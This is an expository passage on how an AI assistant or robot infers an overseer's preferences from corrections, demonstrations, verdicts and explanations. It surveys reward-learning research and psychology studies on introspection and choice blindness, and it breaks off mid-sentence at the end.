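A correction comes from a larger set. When someone pushes a robot arm by an amount $\Delta q$, the options are all the pushes they could have given. Each push stands for a whole trajectory, which the robot finds by keeping the two ends of its path fixed and bending the rest smoothly through the new point. A matrix, $A^{-1}$, spreads the push along the path:

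$$P(\Delta q \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_R + A^{-1}\Delta q)}}{\sum_{\Delta q'} e^{\beta r(\xi_R + A^{-1}\Delta q')}}$$

A demonstration $\xi_D$ stands for itself, and the options are all the trajectories the overseer could have performed:

$$P(\xi_D \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_D)}}{\sum_{\xi} e^{\beta r(\xi)}}$$

A sentence λ stands for all the trajectories that fit it. If $\bar r(\lambda)$ is their average reward, and the sum runs over everything the overseer might have said, then

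$$P(\lambda \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta \bar r(\lambda)}}{\sum_{\lambda'} e^{\beta \bar r(\lambda')}}$$

The assistant can try all four after sending a long draft with no source. Each of the four rules starts with a probability of 25%, and a reply is worth 1 if the rule approves it and 0 if not. A very large β keeps the arithmetic simple, because the overseer then always picks a best option, choosing at random when several tie.

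| What the overseer does | What else they could have done | *Short* | *Sourced* | *Both* | *Either* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the draft, having expected a short, sourced one | Approve it | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Shortens it | Add a source, or leave it alone | 55% | 0% | 18% | 27% |
| Shortens it | Add a source, do both, or leave it alone | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Writes a short, sourced reply | Write any of the other three kinds | 21% | 21% | 43% | 14% |
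| Says "keep it short" | Say "give a source" | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Says "keep it short" | Say "give a source", or ask for both | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The second and third rows show the same edit, which rules out *both* only if the overseer could have made both changes. An overseer who wanted both properties but had time for only one change might just as well have chosen to shorten the draft. The same reasoning applies to the sentences in the last two rows.

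Linguists use the term "pragmatic reasoning" for taking into account what a speaker chose not to say. A robot can obey "do not go into the water" by standing still, but Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who wanted the robot to do nothing would have said so.

(It may seem odd that "keep it short" leaves *either* at 40%. The formula treats the sentence as a request for certain replies, and an overseer who is happy with anything short or sourced could reasonably make that request. "I reject replies because they are long" would be a statement about the reason itself, and needs a different grounding.)

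A choice from $n$ options provides at most $\log_2 n$ bits on average, which is one bit for a verdict and about ten for a demonstration chosen from a thousand possibilities. But more options don't necessarily provide more information. Averaged over the four rules, the demonstration in the table provides 0.5 bits out of a possible 2, because a short, sourced reply suits every rule and the overseer writes one 58% of the time. The correction limited to one change provides 0.68 bits, because that overseer can't turn a bad draft into a short, sourced one. A plain verdict on a short reply with no source provides a full bit if the overseer just applies the rule.

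Feedback also reveals nothing about how much a person values an outcome that all the options share. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a room with a rug, where the unknowns are how much the person cares about the rug, about dirt on it and about reaching the goal. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal doesn't show how much the person cares about reaching it, and neither does a correction if every possible correction ends at the goal. A demonstration does provide evidence about this, because the person could have walked somewhere else.

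The agent can use the formula to decide what to ask for. For each kind of feedback $i$, it computes the expected information gain,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(c \mid r, C_i)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r', C_i)\, b(r')}\right],$$

where $C_i$ is the set of options for that kind, $b$ is the agent's current belief about the reward function and the average runs over the rewards it thinks possible and the choices they would lead to. It then asks for the kind with the highest gain, after allowing for the overseer's time. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tried, demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became best later. If the overseer decides what kind of feedback to give, that decision is itself a choice from a set. Someone who switches a robot off could have nudged it instead, so the robot can infer that a nudge wouldn't have been enough.

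### When the agent assumes the wrong set

The agent can see all the options in a comparison, but it has to guess what else a demonstrator could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when the agent guesses wrong. In the opening example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing the cheaper, larger bag next to it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

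Freedman and colleagues used simulated people and robots to test five kinds of wrong guess about which paths a person could choose from. The robot had to cross a grid of 20 by 20 squares, some covered in lava, without knowing how much the person minded lava or long journeys. The person demonstrated the best path available to them, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set of paths. They ran 24 trials of each kind. Regret is how much worse the robot did than it would have with the right set.

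| Could the person choose the best path in either set? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Has all of the person's options and some extra | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| No | Has all of the person's options and some extra | 0.228 |
| No | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most wrong guesses did no harm. Some helped by making the robot more confident of something true. The average regrets in the top two rows sum to zero. Freedman and colleagues prove that this must happen if the person would give the same demonstration from either set and each mistake is as likely as its reverse.

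The bottom row's worst case had a regret of 24.7, against 1.6 for the row above. In one example, the person had only two paths to choose from, both bad, and picked the one with slightly less lava. Every path in the robot's assumed set was shorter and had less lava than that one, so the robot inferred the opposite of the person's real preference and concluded that they wanted a long walk through lava.

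The assistant could misread the overseer's choice of template if it is wrong about which templates she was offered. Suppose she wants short replies, but her screen offers only a 300-word template and a 250-word one, so she picks the 250-word one. If the assistant thinks she chose among templates of 50, 100 and 250 words, it will conclude that she likes long replies. If it had also assumed a 300-word template was available, it would at least have seen that she passed over something longer.

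Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a set that is too large. This seems a sensible default, but it isn't safe. The peanut robot's set was too large, and so was the robot's set in another of their experiments. There, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's set included one more path, which avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Including that path led to a regret of 0.67. The sets behind the table were also random, whereas real people overlook options for particular reasons. When the agent can ask the person "did you know you could also do this?", that is probably better than guessing which options they considered.

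If the overseer does something the agent had thought impossible, the agent can easily tell that its set of candidates is wrong and fall back on cautious behaviour.

### From 99,999 failures to one showing

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compares kinds of feedback by how long an agent might need to learn from them. The agent takes an action and receives feedback in words, but never sees its reward. It has a set of hypotheses, each describing the task fully enough to determine what every action is worth.

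The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest possible sequence of actions that could each surprise an agent. An action could be surprising if the hypotheses that fit the feedback on the agent's earlier actions still disagree about what the new one is worth. When the dimension is small, the agent needs only a little feedback to learn what every action is worth.

In symbols, let $\ell(a, o, \eta)$ be a score from 0 to 1 for how badly hypothesis η fits feedback $o$ on action $a$. An action $a$ can still surprise the agent after $a_1, \dots, a_n$ if there are two hypotheses η and η′ such that

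$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{o \sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}[\ell(a_i, o, \eta)] - \ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big) \le \epsilon^2 \quad\text{but}\quad |r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)| > \epsilon$$

$f_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the feedback the agent would get if η′ were true, and $\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the best average score any hypothesis could achieve on it. The left side means η fits the feedback from η′ almost as well as any hypothesis could. The right side means the two hypotheses differ on the new action by more than a tolerance ε.

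Xu and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Given a hypothesis, the agent can work out the reward of any action, and the true hypothesis is among those it considers.
- The agent can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with a piece of feedback. This is weaker than knowing whether the hypothesis is true.
- The feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

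These are strong assumptions. An assistant would have to understand each comment well enough to see which reasons it contradicts, and the comments would have to be right on average. Xu and colleagues show that their guarantee weakens only gradually if the consistency check is slightly inaccurate.

Their main example is a problem with $L$ steps and $n$ options at each step, where the reward is 1 for the one correct sequence and 0 for any other. The middle column of the table gives the order of magnitude of the dimension according to Xu and colleagues. The last column gives the worst case, counted directly, for five steps with ten options each.

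| Feedback after each attempt | Dimension | Most failures, 5 steps and 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | $n^L$ | 99,999 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $nL$ | 45 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | $L$ | 5 |
| The whole correct sequence | constant | none after one showing |

There are $10^5$ = 100,000 sequences, and "wrong" eliminates only one, so an unlucky agent fails 99,999 times before only the right one is left. An agent that is told the first step that went wrong can work through the steps in order, making at most nine bad choices at each, or 45 in all. If the feedback also gives the correct choice for that step, each failure settles a step, so the agent fails at most five times.

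The gap grows quickly with the length of the problem. With ten steps, the corresponding numbers are 9,999,999,999, then 90, then 10.

Feedback on every step would narrow the candidates faster than feedback on the first mistake. An agent that saw a tick or a cross beside each step could try a new option at all the crossed steps at once, and would fail at most nine times, however many steps there were. Xu and colleagues have a similar example in which each step is a 0 or a 1. A cross there means the other digit is right, so one marked attempt reveals the whole answer. With 20 steps, an agent told only "right" or "wrong" for the whole sequence might have to try more than a million sequences.

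Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, feedback in words is never harder to learn from than the reward itself, as long as the words distinguish any two hypotheses that differ in reward. Random text fails this condition because it distinguishes no hypotheses, and its dimension is infinite.

### Finding the action and finding the reason

All of these counts measure how soon the agent gets the action right. A demonstration is by far the fastest way to achieve that, but an agent that has seen the correct sequence may not know why it is correct.

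The earlier table of the assistant's posteriors shows this on a small scale. Once the overseer has written a short, sourced reply, the assistant knows what to send and can get approval every time. But all four rules are still possible, with *both* at 43% and *either* at 14%.

The difference between kinds of feedback is clearer in the five-step problem if some steps don't matter. Suppose each step either requires the correct option or accepts any option, and all $2^5 = 32$ combinations are equally likely at first. Each combination is a possible reason for the overseer's approval. A demonstration shows one acceptable sequence but leaves all 32 reasons possible, because the agent can't see which of the five choices the overseer cared about. The agent can then change one step of that sequence and ask for a verdict. A rejection means the step matters, and an approval means it doesn't. Testing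 each step this way identifies the reason in five verdicts.

The feedback that did worst in Xu and colleagues' table is what narrows the candidates here, but only because the demonstration came first. An agent that started by asking for verdicts on random sequences might wait a very long time for an approval. This fits what Jeon and colleagues found about starting with demonstrations and then moving on to comparisons.

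The dimension is also not a lower limit on how long learning takes. Xu and colleagues describe feedback that reveals the best action but nothing about what other actions are worth. The dimension can then be infinite, because the hypotheses may never agree about those other actions, yet the agent can act perfectly after one message. Xu and colleagues think the true difficulty of learning may lie somewhere between finding the best behaviour and identifying every reward. Even identifying every reward would not fully identify the overseer's reason, because some ambiguities about why an action has its reward remain however much data the agent gets.

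### Corrections that change one thing

A correction usually changes several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what was wrong. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop on a table. The drag also changes the arm's distance from the table's edge, the length of its path and its posture. The person could have had any of these in mind.

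A common way to learn from such a push is to give each feature of the movement a weight and adjust every weight in proportion to how much the push changed that feature. The robot would then learn a little about the laptop and a little about posture, and what it learns about posture may be false. Bajcsy and colleagues, whose work Ngui and colleagues summarise, found that robots learned fewer unintended lessons when they updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most.

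The same assumption, that the overseer cared about whichever feature changed most, could also help the assistant. If an overseer cuts a paragraph that contains an apology, the draft may be 40% shorter but only slightly less polite, so the assistant would infer that the overseer wanted a shorter draft. But there is no natural way to compare a 40% cut in length with the loss of one apology, so it can be unclear which feature changed most. The inference also fails if the overseer wanted to remove the apology, or wanted both changes.

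Ngui and colleagues propose letting the person correct the scene instead of the robot. The robot repeats the same movement while the person moves objects until the movement is acceptable. Since the path, speed and posture don't change, only the object that moved can explain the edit. Some preferences can be conveyed only this way. For example, a person can't show by pushing the arm that the cup should stay away from the laptop.

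In their hardest test for corrections, a cup stood next to the laptop and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. When the corrections changed the robot's movement, all four models learned to avoid the area where the laptop and the cup had both been, rather than the laptop alone. When the corrections moved the laptop instead, a model built around the positions of objects relative to the robot's hand came close to the right answer. Two models that had to learn these relations avoided too wide an area, and an older method, whose input lacked enough information about the scene, never connected the preference to the laptop.

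In another test, the preference was for the robot to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The robot also received examples with a closed cup, in which nothing it did mattered. The older method could not represent whether a cup was open, so it learned the same thing for both cups. The two models that had done worse with the laptop did better in this test, and came close to zero error with the closed cup.

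The researchers made all of these corrections themselves, so it isn't clear that ordinary users would think of moving the laptop. But the idea carries over to other tasks. An overseer could leave the assistant's long reply unchanged and edit the customer's question until the reply becomes acceptable. If adding "please explain in detail" is enough, the problem was that the reply was too long for the original question.

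All of this requires a list of features, which people may also help to supply. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, watched 25 people choose signals for a small household robot from thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. They used the signals each person tried out or ignored to learn which differences between signals matter to people. In a second study with 42 other people, the resulting features worked better for learning preferences than features computed from the signals alone.

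### Naming the feature

The overseer can also say which feature matters. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, study a learner that receives a label together with a feature that separates one case from another. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, describe an exchange in which the learner sees a picture of an animal, guesses "zebra", and supports the guess with an earlier picture of a zebra. The teacher replies that the animal is a horse because, unlike the earlier zebra, it has no stripes.

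Suppose the assistant expects a new draft to pass because a similar one did. The overseer rejects it and adds that, unlike the earlier draft, this one has no source. If that were the only difference between the drafts, the comment would be redundant. But real drafts differ in many ways. If these two differ in 200 properties, the rejection alone shows only that at least one of the 200 matters, and the comment identifies it as the missing source.

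If only one of 1,024 properties matters, an overseer can identify it immediately by naming it. Without that explanation, the assistant needs at least ten verdicts, because each can at best halve the possibilities. Ten are enough only if the assistant writes drafts that split the remaining properties exactly in half each time, which would be hard if one property is "mentions refunds" and another is "sounds sincere".

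Dasgupta and colleagues prove more generally that the number of mistakes their learner makes depends on how complicated the overseer's rule is, not on how many features there are, even if there are infinitely many. Bar Oz and colleagues give an exact limit for one family of rules. Suppose certain groups of cases share a verdict, each group is defined by properties that must all hold, and everything else gets a default verdict. With $R$ groups and at most $M$ properties in each, the best learner makes at most $R \times M$ mistakes. *Both* is one group with two properties, and *either* is two groups with one property each. With each rule, the assistant therefore needs at most two mistakes, whatever else varies between drafts. Bar Oz and colleagues also construct an extreme case in which a learner that is told the features makes at most one mistake, while one given only labels can make an unlimited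 number.

Naming a feature may take the overseer very little effort. Poulis and Dasgupta (2017) argue in *Learning with Feature Feedback* that someone who has already read a document to label it can often do this with essentially no extra effort.

Still, a named feature is only part of a reason. The comment "It has no source" shows that sources matter, but not whether a source is enough or the reply must also be short. In the notation of reasons structures, the comment identifies a member of $N$ but reveals little about the weighing relation. That is why the limit for *both* is two mistakes instead of one.

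The overseer may also name the wrong feature. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) shows that even with some bad feedback, a learner's mistakes can be kept within a limit that doesn't depend on the number of features. Bar Oz and colleagues show that this isn't possible for every kind of rule. In some problems that are easy with a perfect teacher, no method can ensure that a learner with an imperfect teacher eventually stops making avoidable mistakes. How far people's explanations can be trusted is a separate question.

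### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran one of the broadest comparisons so far. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments: six in which a simulated body learns to run, hop or swim, one with a robot arm and three with traffic. In every environment they knew the true reward function and used it, or agents already trained on it, to produce the feedback:

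- ratings from 1 to 10 of a stretch of behaviour;
- comparisons between two stretches;
- demonstrations by a trained expert agent;
- corrections, in which the expert does better from the same starting point;
- descriptions, which give a score to a whole cluster of similar situations and actions;
- comparisons between two such clusters.

Metz and colleagues limited each kind of feedback to 10,000 items, and the stretches of behaviour were up to 50 steps long. They repeated the main experiments with five separately generated sets of feedback. From each set they trained a model of the reward function, then trained a new agent on that model.

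When feedback was perfect, several kinds of feedback produced good agents, and in three environments some of these agents matched the expert. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally worked best, although demonstrations did better in the swimming task. Comparisons between stretches of behaviour, the usual choice for training language models, had no general advantage.

When the feedback was accurate, the rewards learned from ratings, comparisons and descriptions all correlated strongly with the true rewards in the running, hopping and swimming tasks. When Metz and colleagues added noise, the correlation fell further for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions. Collecting fewer ratings also made the results noticeably worse. Reducing the number of comparisons did less harm, which makes comparisons attractive when the overseer has little time.

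Rewards learned from demonstrations and corrections correlated less with the true ones, yet an agent could still learn well from them. In the humanoid task, agents performed almost as well as the expert even when the learned reward was quite unlike the true one, especially with demonstrations. In a task with a four-legged body, the learned rewards matched the true ones closely, but the agents did poorly. Across all the tasks, the match between learned and true rewards was only weakly related to the agent's performance.

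The experiment shows the same gap between action and reason. The demonstrations worked well judged by the agent's performance, but poorly as a way to learn what the overseer cared about. However, a low correlation does not prove that the inferred reason is wrong. Potential shaping can change every number in a reward function without changing the best behaviour, so some of the mismatch may be harmless.

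The strong result for descriptions should be read with care because the descriptions were simulated. Each one gave the average true reward for a cluster of similar moments, such as those in which the body leans forward at a certain speed. A human overseer would have to understand the clusters and put an accurate number on each. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions would be hard to collect from people. Their noise was also simple random error, whereas a tired or hurried overseer makes mistakes that follow a pattern. The results are therefore better evidence of what each kind of feedback could offer than of what people would provide.

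Using all six kinds of feedback together didn't reliably help. When Metz and colleagues averaged the six reward models, the result matched the best single kind in one running task but did no better than the average single kind in a walking task. Smaller mixtures looked more promising in early trials on the running task, where every pair that left out corrections did better than either kind alone.

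## Asking the overseer with test cases and explanations

After a thousand verdicts on the same two kinds of reply, the assistant still has four candidate rules. It could narrow them to one by showing the overseer two new drafts, one short with no source and the other long with a source, because each rule predicts a different pair of verdicts. For example, if the overseer approved the first and rejected the second, only *short* would remain.

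This works if the overseer never makes mistakes and approval means that the reply is acceptable as it stands. Suppose the overseer presses the wrong button 10% of the time. If they approve the short draft and reject the long one, the probability of *short* rises from 25% to 81%, while *both* and *either* fall to 9% each and *sourced* falls to 1%. If the overseer gives the same verdicts on two new drafts of the same kinds, *short* reaches about 98%.

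### What a question is worth

Before it sends a draft, the assistant can work out the verdict's expected information gain, the measure that Jeon and colleagues use to choose between kinds of feedback. For a yes-or-no verdict it comes to

$$\text{gain} = H(p) - \sum_{\text{rules}} P(\text{rule})\, H(p_{\text{rule}}), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the overall chance of approval, and $p_{\text{rule}}$ is the chance of approval if the overseer uses a given rule. $H$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event. The subtraction removes the uncertainty from the overseer's slips, since the assistant learns nothing about the rule from those.

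For a short draft with no source, approval and rejection are equally likely, so $H(p)$ is 1 bit. Under any single rule, the chance of approval is either 90% or 10%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the gain from the verdict is about 0.53 bits. For another short, sourced draft, the chance of approval is 90% under all four rules, so the gain is 0.47 − 0.47 = 0.

An agent learns less from repeating a question than from asking a new one. Once the overseer has approved a short, unsourced draft, a second draft of that kind provides only 0.21 bits of information, while a long, sourced one still provides 0.53.

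The exact calculation gets slow when there are thousands of candidates, so designers often use something simpler.

| Method | Draft it picks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | The one whose verdict is hardest to predict | Favours drafts on which the overseer is erratic |
| Query by committee | The one on which a handful of well-fitting rules disagree most | Overlooks rules outside the handful |
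| Volume removal | The one whose verdict will eliminate the most candidates | In its simplest form, one slip can eliminate the true rule |
| Expected information gain | The one with the largest gain | Needs a good feedback model and a lot of computation |

Uncertainty sampling chooses the draft whose verdict is hardest to predict, so it can easily choose an uninformative one. Suppose the overseer's mood decides the verdict on any draft with a joke in it, so such a draft has a 50% chance of approval under every rule. The assistant is already 70% sure of *short* and gives the other rules 10% each. It gives a short, unsourced draft a 74% chance of approval, so the verdict on the draft with a joke is harder to predict. Uncertainty sampling therefore picks the draft with a joke, which would provide no information about the rule, over the short, unsourced draft, which would provide an expected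 0.36 bits.

A good test draft also isolates the feature being tested. Adding a source makes a reply longer, so an overseer who rejects it may be objecting to the length. The assistant could keep the length the same by cutting a sentence elsewhere, provided that the cut doesn't affect the overseer's judgment.

### Properties that every option shares

Suppose the company's software puts a polite greeting at the top of every draft. "Approve if short" and "approve if short and polite" then predict the same verdict on everything the assistant can send, so the expected gain from any draft in telling the two rules apart is zero.

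The assistant originally had a similar problem with short, sourced replies, but it could solve that one by writing something new. Here someone would have to switch the greeting off, or the assistant would have to ask about it in words. Otherwise the question remains unanswered until the software changes and the greetings disappear.

Properties that all the drafts share are easy to miss. The drafts may all be in English, concern the same products and reach the overseer during office hours. Test drafts, unlike ordinary ones, also share the property of having been written as tests. If the overseer can tell, they may read the test drafts more carefully.

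### Choosing the surroundings of a demonstrator

An agent that learns from demonstrations may be able to choose where the demonstrator acts, though not what they do. Amin and Singh show how much this can help. In one of their examples, a creature in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. An observer can't tell whether it also likes square y a little, because y lies on a shortest path to x. With the walls moved, the creature goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven. The observer now knows that the creature values y, and roughly how much compared with x.

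Amin and Singh separate two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward function. Some reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, which they call representational unidentifiability. In their setting, where the reward depends only on the situation the agent arrives in and the task never ends, these are exactly the functions

$$R' = \alpha R + c, \quad \alpha > 0$$

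They compare the choice of scale to counting in dollars or cents. The remaining ambiguity is experimental unidentifiability, where the environments tried so far don't distinguish two functions but another environment would.

If the observer can build any environment at all from a fixed set of $d$ situations, they can remove the experimental kind with a number of environments that grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where ε is the error they will tolerate on a scale from 0 to 1. The method has two stages:

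1. Find the best and worst situations by a knockout tournament. The observer pairs the situations off and lets the demonstrator either stay put or move to the other one in the pair. Each environment tests all the pairs at once, so each round halves the contenders.
2. Place everything else between those two. In each remaining situation, the demonstrator can stay, or take a gamble that leads for good to the worst situation with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The observer adjusts α by halves until the demonstrator is close to indifferent.

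With 1,024 situations, it takes ten environments to find the best one and ten more to find the worst. Seven more environments, each halving the range of possible values for every other situation, then place those values to within 0.01, for a total of 27 environments.

The second stage recovers the strength of the overseer's preferences as well as their order. The earlier overseer's scores for the four kinds of reply ran from 3 down to 0, with a short, unsourced reply worth 2. If this overseer had to choose between getting that reply for certain and a gamble between the best kind and the worst, it would take the gamble only if the chance of the best were above two thirds.

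The conditions are demanding. The demonstrator must always act optimally, because one early mistake in a binary search sends the observer into the wrong half. The observer must see what the demonstrator would do in every situation, including those the demonstrator never reaches. The demonstrator must also care about something, since someone indifferent to everything may behave in any way, and no number of environments can rule out indifference.

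Few observers can rearrange the world so freely, so Amin and Singh also consider one who must pick from a fixed list of environments. Trying all of them is then the best anyone could do. To save time, the observer can go greedily, choosing at each step the environment that will eliminate the largest volume of reward functions even if the demonstrator's behaviour turns out as uninformative as possible. If the best possible strategy guarantees eliminating a volume $\text{OPT}_n$ with $n$ environments, the greedy one comes within ε of that after

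$$B = n \ln(\text{OPT}_n/\varepsilon)$$

environments. Getting within 1% takes about 4.6 times as many as the ideal strategy would need.

In a simulation, the observer could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the best result from any of the standard methods tested still misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. After 25 mazes chosen greedily, the largest error was about 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy method had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. The simulated creature never made a mistake, so the simulation is a fair test of how to choose mazes, but the task was easier than it would be with real mice or people.

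### What one explanation is worth

An assistant that asks the overseer for the rule may learn little more than it would from the overseer's verdict on one well-chosen test case. Suppose the overseer names the true rule 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. The answer reduces the assistant's uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.36, a gain of about 0.64 bits. One well-chosen verdict provides 0.53 bits, and two provide 1.06.

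This comparison slightly understates the value of explanations because it assumes the true rule is already on the assistant's list. An overseer who says "it sounds cold" names a property the assistant wasn't considering, which a verdict can't do. The overseer can also point out that a property matters even when every draft has it, for example by saying "I'd reject this without the greeting."

Even an honest explanation is usually partial. Suppose the overseer approves a short, sourced reply "because it is sourced". An overseer who uses *sourced* would say this, but one who uses *both* or *either* might also say it and not mention the length. If overseers who use *both* or *either* pick one of the reply's two good points at random, the explanation leaves *sourced* with a probability of 50%, *both* and *either* with 25% each, and *short* with zero. On average, this kind of explanation provides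 0.5 bits of information, slightly less than a verdict from an overseer who is wrong one time in ten.

When people explain a verdict, they reasonably mention what is unusual about the case or what they think the listener doesn't know, rather than everything that had to be in place. More specific questions recover some of what they leave out. "Would you have approved it without the source?" and "Would the source have been enough if the reply were long?" cover the same cases as the two test drafts. The answers distinguish between all the rules if the overseer can predict their own verdicts.

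### Whether people know their own reasons

Psychologists have long argued about how well people can explain their own judgements. The sceptical side goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which claimed that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. On this view, people explain themselves by picking a cause that seems plausible, and they are right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

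In their best-known study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to an overseer's work, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and acted either warm or cold. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, appearance and mannerisms, which were essentially the same in both. They said these features had made them like him less, but their dislike of him had come first. Similarly, an overseer put off by a draft's length could judge its source to be weak, and then give the weak source as the reason for disapproving.

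People also cite factors that had no effect on them. In one study, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them without its description of a messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports contained little that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

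Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that this attempt to bias the selection mostly failed, because their predictions about what would have an effect were no more accurate than their participants' reports. This is a fair point about plausibility, but it leaves open how often people are wrong about ordinary choices.

The psychologist Peter White objected that people report more accurately when they remember the events in question, but *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed his data and found no evidence for this. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the philosophical objection that the stocking study asked about the wrong thing, because shoppers might know how they made the decision without knowing what caused the process to go as it did. An agent needs to know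 both how the overseer decides, such as by checking for sources, and what influences that process, such as whether drafts at the end of the queue are judged more leniently.

The best recent evidence is more favourable to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes. Participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute and what method they had used to decide. The researchers compared these reports with the weights and methods they inferred from the choices.

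| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and inferred weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| People who named the right overall method (guessing gives 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the homes. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted higher. About half the participants in those studies had used a single attribute, which makes the task easy, but the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those participants.

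Morris and colleagues also paid other people to work out the weights from a participant's choices. These observers did worse than the participants, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. So the participants weren't just making the guess any outsider would make.

The gap between the two rows of the table may be the most useful finding for an agent. People were good at saying which attributes had counted and by how much, but more than half got the method wrong. If overseers are similar, an agent has more reason to trust "sources matter to me" than "a source is enough", but it needs the second kind of statement to tell *sourced* from *both*.

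The conditions favoured the participants, because they had the attributes in front of them and were told at the start to notice how they chose. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no questionnaire or ability test predicted who would do well. A designer therefore can't identify self-aware overseers by asking how self-aware they are.

The weights people say they use match their choices less well for some decisions they care about. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, the weights parents said they used and the weights inferred from their choices would have led to different schools in about 16% of 2,828 decisions.

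### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, remark that Nisbett and Wilson's article was widely cited but that no experimental programme followed it up. Their own contribution was choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained the choice. In three of fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. They failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

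Later studies found a smaller effect. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how likeable faces were on a ten-point scale, then showed them some of their ratings moved by three points. People missed the change about 41% of the time. When they were later told that some ratings had been altered and tried to recall their own, they gave the altered one in only 3% of cases. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, the researchers altered people's answers to a questionnaire, and people failed to correct 39% of the changes.

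People may also notice more than they say. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured people's pupils as they explained their choices of photographs or faces, because pupils widen with surprise. Their pupils widened when the picture had been swapped for one they hadn't chosen, whether or not they said anything. Participants also identified swaps afterwards that they hadn't mentioned at the time. They may have kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or didn't want to complain.

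Grassi and colleagues conclude that choice blindness is partly a reluctance to speak up. This seems right for many of the swaps, though a wider pupil doesn't prove that someone knew what was wrong, and some of the comparisons rest on very few people. Someone who misses a swap and someone who is too polite to mention it can both give a fluent reason for a verdict they never gave. If a software fault recorded an overseer's approval as a rejection, the overseer might explain the rejection anyway, so it helps to ask "did you reject this?" before asking why.

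Moral judgements have a similar problem, known as moral dumbfounding. Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000) told people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, with contraception, and come to no harm. Many called it wrong and gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the risk to a child. When the interviewer pointed this out, they still called it wrong but couldn't say why. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) objected that many people don't believe the assurance that nobody gets hurt, so they do have a reason. McHugh and colleagues (2017) reproduced the effect, but its size depended on whether they counted only people who admitted having no reason or also those who just repeated that the act was wrong.

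An overseer could look dumbfounded for the same two reasons. Suppose they reject a draft for having no source, the assistant adds one, and they reject it again. The missing source may not have been the real objection. Or the overseer may not trust the new source, in which case the stated reason was the real one and the assistant hasn't yet addressed it.

### Checking a stated reason against new verdicts

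None of this means that the assistant should ignore explanations. It can treat one as a hypothesis and test it:

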